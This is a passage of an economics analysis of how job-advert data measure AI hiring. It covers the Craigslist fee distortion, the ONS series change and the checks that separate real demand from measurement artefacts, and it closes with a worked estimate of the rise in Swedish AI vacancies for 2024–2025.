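User postings should be the better sign of how widely firms use AI, but they are harder to identify. A request for Keras usually reflects the job, while "AI tools" can appear in an advertisement for unrelated reasons. Borri and colleagues identified user postings from phrases such as "AI tools", "leverage AI" and "AI-assisted", and found that they made up 2.3% of their sample. That figure is an average over four and a half years at listed companies, not a current estimate for the whole US economy. Borri and colleagues also do not report how many of these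 phrases referred to the job itself.

User postings are also more sensitive to ordinary turnover. Suppose two firms, each with 100 employees, give everyone an AI assistant. Each year, 20 people leave the first firm and five leave the second. If both firms mention the assistant in every advertisement, the first will place four times as many user postings, although the two use AI equally. An industry with high turnover, such as retail, would appear to adopt AI faster than one where people stay for decades, such as public administration. The AI share of a firm's total postings removes this difference, which is a good reason to use it when comparing firms or industries.

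The American and Swedish firm-level studies identify AI postings mainly by technical terms, and their data end in 2018 and 2022, before most office workers had access to a chatbot. Their results are therefore mainly about postings for developers. But about nine in ten of the Norwegian AI postings that PwC counted in 2025 were for users, and most of the Swedish ones asked only for AI literacy or applied skills. The link that Engberg and colleagues found between AI spending and AI vacancies may not hold for these postings.

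Sweden already has the data to test this properly. Engberg and colleagues linked Platsbanken's advertisements to individual firms' answers to a Statistics Sweden survey, which has included questions about AI every year since 2023. Repeating the match for 2023–2025 and counting developer and user postings separately would show how many AI-using firms advertise for each kind of worker, and how many of the firms that advertise report using AI.

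## How can a real change in AI hiring be told from a change in measurement?

Linking advertisements to survey answers firm by firm takes confidential data and a research team. Most users of AI posting counts have only the published totals and must judge from those whether a rise is real. Ten years ago, labour economists faced the same problem with job postings in general, and their methods also work for AI postings.

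### The Craigslist effect

Since 2005 the Conference Board, an American business research organisation, has published Help Wanted OnLine, a monthly count of online job advertisements. Until 2012, an index that adjusts this count for the gradual move of job advertising to the internet moved closely with job openings in the US government's vacancy survey. Between the end of 2012 and the end of 2015, the index rose by 4% while job openings in the survey rose by 48%.

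Cajner and Ratner (2016), in *A Cautionary Note on the Help Wanted Online Data*, traced part of the gap to the price of job ads on Craigslist, a classified advertising site and one of five job boards that together carried about 60% of online vacancies. Craigslist had attracted employers with free ads while rivals charged $250 to $500. It then began charging $25 in one metropolitan area after another.

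Because the fees were staggered, Cajner and Ratner, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, could group areas by the date the fee arrived (November 2012, October 2013, December 2014 or December 2015) and plot each group against areas where the fee had not changed. The number of advertisements fell when the fee arrived, sometimes sharply. They estimated the effect with a regression on 52 metropolitan areas, adjusting for permanent differences between areas and for anything that affected all of them in the same month. The regression included the current month's price and those of the previous four months, because employers took time to react.

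By the end of 2015, Craigslist's price rises since the end of 2011 had lowered the total number of advertisements by an estimated 12% and the number of new ones by an estimated 22%. This explains only about a quarter of the gap between the index and the survey. The estimate assumes that advertising would otherwise have followed similar trends in areas with and without a new fee, which may be wrong because Craigslist chose where to charge.

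The index fell by another 15% in the year after November 2015. Sotherland and Hershbein (2016), in *Labor Economists Scratch Their Heads At The Curious Case of Craigslist*, compared it with a second set of jobs data and concluded that demand for labour might be getting stronger.

A fee like this would also distort the share of job postings that are for AI jobs. If none of the missing advertisements had been for AI jobs, a 12% fall in the total would have raised the AI share by 14%, and a 22% fall in new advertisements would have raised the AI share of new ones by 28%, without any change in employers' demand for AI workers.

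### A British series that changed what it counts

A statistical office can also change its measure. In October 2024, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2024) stopped updating its series of live online adverts from the job site Adzuna. In January 2025, it introduced data from Textkernel, a company that collects adverts from about 90,000 job boards and recruitment pages, and switched its main measure from live adverts to new ones.

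For a while ONS also published counts of live Textkernel adverts by occupation and district. Henseke, Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Nine Raters, One Index*, used both the live count and the count of new adverts, and noted that ONS discontinued only the live count, in July 2025. ONS can still produce the live count, and in November 2025 it answered a request with *Quarterly snapshots of online job adverts, split by standard occupation classification, UK* (2025), which runs to the third quarter of that year.

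ONS counted 1.43 million live adverts in August 2024, while its *Economic activity and social change in the UK, real-time indicators* (2025) put new adverts at about 760,000 in June 2025. Joining the two series would produce a false fall of 47%. The two measures can also move in opposite directions. The *Labour Market Tracker* (2025) from REC, a trade body for recruiters, reports that live adverts in Lightcast's UK data rose by 3.4% in July 2025 while new ones fell by 9.2%. This can happen if employers take longer to fill jobs or if old adverts stay online.

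A count of live adverts will be wrong if the provider misjudges which adverts have closed. Between April 2020 and December 2021, Textkernel's software recorded many live adverts as expired, and ONS had to estimate new closing dates for them. Counts of new adverts avoid most of that problem but can still be distorted by missing sources. In June 2025 the count of new adverts fell by 9% from the previous month, which ONS attributed mainly to one large source missing from Textkernel's delivery.

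### Fixed sources and fixed skill lists

An analyst who has the individual postings can remove the effect of websites entering or leaving the data by calculating growth only from sites that appear in both periods. In the UK, ONS found 15% more new adverts in March 2025 than a year earlier. The official survey, however, showed 14.7% fewer vacancies in February to April 2025 than a year before, according to an ONS bulletin that Caithness Business reproduced. ONS warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

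Textkernel added a large new source to its data in May 2024, between the two Marches, and ONS notes in its user guide that this raised the counts of both live and new adverts. Leaving that source out would show how much of the 15% it contributed. It is unlikely to explain the whole 15%, because it was already in the data in November 2024, when ONS reported 7% fewer new adverts than a year before.

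Using a fixed set of sources would not have revealed the Craigslist effect, because Craigslist stayed in the data while employers left the site. A fixed set also becomes less representative as employers move to newer sites, so it can show a decline when recruitment has only moved elsewhere.

The equivalent check for skills is to run one list of AI terms, with one version of the software, over all the advertisements, old and new. Sweden is a good place to do this. *Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses 4.6 million advertisements from Platsbanken, the public register, dated January 2020 to February 2026. The paper is about how AI exposure relates to job postings and to the age of employees, but the advertisements and code are free to download, so anyone could count AI terms in the same files.

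An old list of AI search terms tends to understate growth and an updated one tends to overstate it, so it is best to run both. If AI postings grow by 40% with the older list and 60% with the newer one, up to 20 percentage points of the growth depend on the choice of terms. Neither list can show whether an employer who writes "AI tools" needs someone who can use them. Finding that out requires reading a sample of advertisements, as Norway's committee on skill needs did.

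### Versions, shares and employers

When two versions of a dataset cover the same year, as PwC's two editions do, any difference between them must come from measurement. Such comparisons require saving each version, since ONS, for example, revises its advert series whenever it receives new data. They are impossible for the most recent year, usually the one people care about, because it has only one version. They also can't reveal an error that both versions share. A second download of the 2015 Help Wanted data would have contained the same low count, because employers had never placed the missing advertisements.

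It helps to compare the number of AI postings with their share of all postings, because the two can mislead in different circumstances. Expanding coverage in equal proportion for AI and other jobs raises only the number, while a fall in other hiring raises only the share. If both rise, neither change alone can explain it, though the two together could. Both would also rise if the database added sources with a high proportion of AI jobs, or if its software classified more advertisements as AI jobs, just as they would if demand really grew.

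Counting the employers that place AI postings protects against a different error, in which postings jump because one large employer adds AI to its advertisement template. Each Platsbanken posting lists the employer and the number of positions. The data that Lodefalk and colleagues used had nearly twice as many positions as postings, so a count of positions can also differ considerably from a count of postings.

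Counting the employers that mention AI in their advertisements would not distinguish a real rise in AI hiring from a fashion for mentioning AI that spreads across thousands of employers. The count also rises when firms advertise more jobs of any kind, but comparing employers that placed a similar number of advertisements in both years reduces this effect.

### Checks against other data

Reweighting adjusts a count of postings so that it agrees with a survey of employers. The *Total New Vacancies (TNV) series* (2025), from the government agency Jobs and Skills Australia, starts with online advertisements and uses a survey of employers' recruitment to allow for changes in how much they recruit online. The correction can be large. For the November 2025 quarter, the agency's *New vacancy data uncovers hidden labour demand* reports 26,900 online advertisements for automotive and engineering trades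 workers but an estimated 40,100 vacancies.

A survey of this kind might have detected the Craigslist effect, because employers could have reported that they were advertising less online. But reweighting by occupation gives every advertisement in an occupation the same weight, so it doesn't correct for AI postings being overrepresented within software development, or for wrongly tagged postings.

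It also relies on software putting each advert in the right occupation. When ONS tested its method on 1,000 adverts, it was right 65% of the time at the most detailed level and 74% for broader groups. For example, the software put "General Dentist" under waste disposal managers because the closest job title in the official index was "General dealer".

The broadest check is to compare sources that different organisations built separately, which is how the problem with Help Wanted OnLine came to light. But a disagreement alone isn't enough to tell which source is wrong. REC reported that Lightcast's new UK postings were 11.0% lower in July 2025 than a year earlier, while ONS found a fall of only 1% in Textkernel's. Lightcast had a data problem that month, which may explain the difference.

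Agreement between sources is also less convincing when they share inputs. Two companies that copy advertisements from the same job boards will miss the same employers. If employers start mentioning AI in advertisements for unchanged jobs, every source based on advertisements will show a rise. Surveys of employers and records of hires do not have this weakness.

### Sweden from 2024 to 2025

PwC counted about 26,000 AI postings in Sweden in 2024 and 43,000 in 2025, a rise of 65%. Total postings rose by 8.3%, from 1,290,874 to 1,398,150, so the AI share rose from 2.0% to 3.1%, an increase of 53%. The figures for both years come from the same edition, which rules out errors from joining editions.

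The sources that Lightcast added in January 2026 raised its count of Swedish postings by an estimated 4% for 2024 and 7% for 2025. If PwC's data include these sources, they alone would produce about 3% growth between the two years (1.07 divided by 1.04). Removing that effect from the AI count leaves growth of 61%.

Wider coverage could not explain the jump in AI postings from 26,000 to 43,000 if it increased AI and other postings in the same proportion. Even if new sources had produced the whole 8.3% rise in total postings, AI postings would have reached only about 28,200. To reach 43,000 this way, total postings would have needed to grow to about 2.1 million.

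New sources with many AI jobs could raise the measured AI share more. By Lightcast's estimates, the added sources supplied about 50,000 Swedish postings in 2024 and 91,000 in 2025. If their AI share was the ordinary 2.0% in 2024, and the share on all other websites was 2.0% in both years, then 18% of the added sources' postings in 2025 would have had to be AI postings to produce the published total. Even in the US information industry, the AI share in Lightcast's data was only about 13%, so the added sources probably explain a small part of the rise.

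Changes that Lightcast's estimates leave out are harder to rule out. Lightcast also does routine work on the dataset, and adding one specialised job board with 15,000 AI postings would raise the Swedish total by only 1%, which could be hard to notice. PwC reports that the AI share rose in all eight sectors, so a single technology job board is a less likely explanation. But PwC's sector labels look unreliable, because they place 18.9% of all Swedish postings in energy, utilities and resources.

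A new skill list could also make AI hiring appear to grow, because new terms match few old advertisements. In the United States, Lightcast's new group of skills for agentic AI made up at most 9% of AI postings in 2025. If the share in Sweden were also 9%, and if there were no such postings in 2024 and none of the 2025 ones named another AI skill, leaving them out would cut Swedish growth from 65% to 50%.

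New wording could explain far more. If AI postings had grown only as fast as all postings, there would have been about 14,800 fewer in 2025, or about 1% of all Swedish postings. That gap could arise if one employer in a hundred added a phrase about AI to its advertisements for ordinary jobs, assuming these employers placed an average number of advertisements.

PwC's division of AI postings into user and developer jobs gives some idea of how likely it is that the growth reflects a change in wording rather than in hiring. User jobs grew by 71.4%, or about 16,000, which implies a rise from about 22,400 to 38,400. Developer jobs grew by 34.5%, or about 1,100, which implies a rise from about 3,200 to 4,300. More than nine tenths of the increase was therefore in user jobs, where a loosely worded request for AI skills can be enough for a posting to count. Developer postings require advanced skills,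 so a change in wording is less likely to produce them, yet their share of all postings still rose by 24%.

The developer label isn't fully reliable either. PwC found that developer jobs made up 25.3% of AI postings in health industries, a higher share than in any other sector, including technology. Hospitals and drug companies do recruit AI specialists, but it would be surprising if their AI postings were more often for developers than those of technology firms.

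### What the other Swedish sources show

Official vacancies do not support the 8.3% growth in PwC's total. Statistics Sweden estimated 169,500 openings in the second quarter of 2024. Its estimate for the second quarter of 2026 was 159,500, 8% more than a year earlier, which implies about 147,700 in the second quarter of 2025. Openings therefore fell about 13% between the second quarters of 2024 and 2025 under the same survey design, though this comparison covers only one quarter of the year and has a wide margin of error.

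The register data don't suggest a boom either. Lodefalk and colleagues found that Platsbanken postings fell in occupations with both high and low AI exposure after the Swedish central bank began raising interest rates in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT appeared. Because the decline covers several years, it doesn't rule out some recovery in 2025.

PwC's total and the official figures could both be right if employers filled jobs faster, since more new postings could then appear while fewer vacancies were open at any time. Otherwise, Lightcast's coverage of Sweden probably grew by more than 3%. If vacancies fell by 13% and postings rose by 8.3%, postings per vacancy rose by about 24%. If that rise was the same for AI and other jobs, AI vacancies grew by 33% rather than 65%, but their share of all vacancies still rose by 53%.

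The register also shows an increase in AI postings. TechSverige's count of AI mentions tripled between the same two years, although the size of that increase is doubtful. New wording in job ads would raise both counts.

The next table shows the remaining range, which depends on how many of the extra user postings (the growth beyond the 8.3% growth in all postings) reflect a real need for AI skills. The third column assumes that all vacancies grew by 5%, which is PwC's total after allowing for the added sources, and the fourth assumes that they fell by 13%, the official figure.

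| Extra user postings that reflect a real need | Change in AI share of vacancies | Change in AI vacancies if all vacancies rose 5% | Change in AI vacancies if all vacancies fell 13% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +3% | +8% | −10% |
| Half | +29% | +35% | +12% |
| All | +54% | +62% | +34% |

The real AI share of Swedish vacancies therefore rose from 2.0% in 2024 to somewhere between 2.1% and 3.1% in 2025. The change in the number of AI vacancies may have been anywhere from a fall of a tenth to a rise of three fifths. These ranges assume that PwC's count for 2024 is right, that the developer postings are genuine in both years, that the same skill list and software apply to both, and that any change in coverage affected AI jobs and other jobs equally. If a new source had a high share of AI jobs, the true change could be below the range. If Lightcast's software missed Swedish terms that spread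 quickly in 2025, as it seems to have done in Norway, the true change could be above the range.

The top row is unlikely, because it assumes that every extra user posting is empty wording in a year when the share of Swedish firms using AI in production nearly doubled. The bottom row is also doubtful, since only about half of the AI mentions that Indeed studied in the United States concerned building AI or working with it directly. The middle row is a reasonable guess, but it applies an American proportion to Sweden.

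Reading a random sample of 400 Swedish user postings from each year would be the easiest way to narrow the range. It would show, to within about five percentage points, what proportion actually require AI skills. PwC's next edition will also provide a second version of the 2025 figure.
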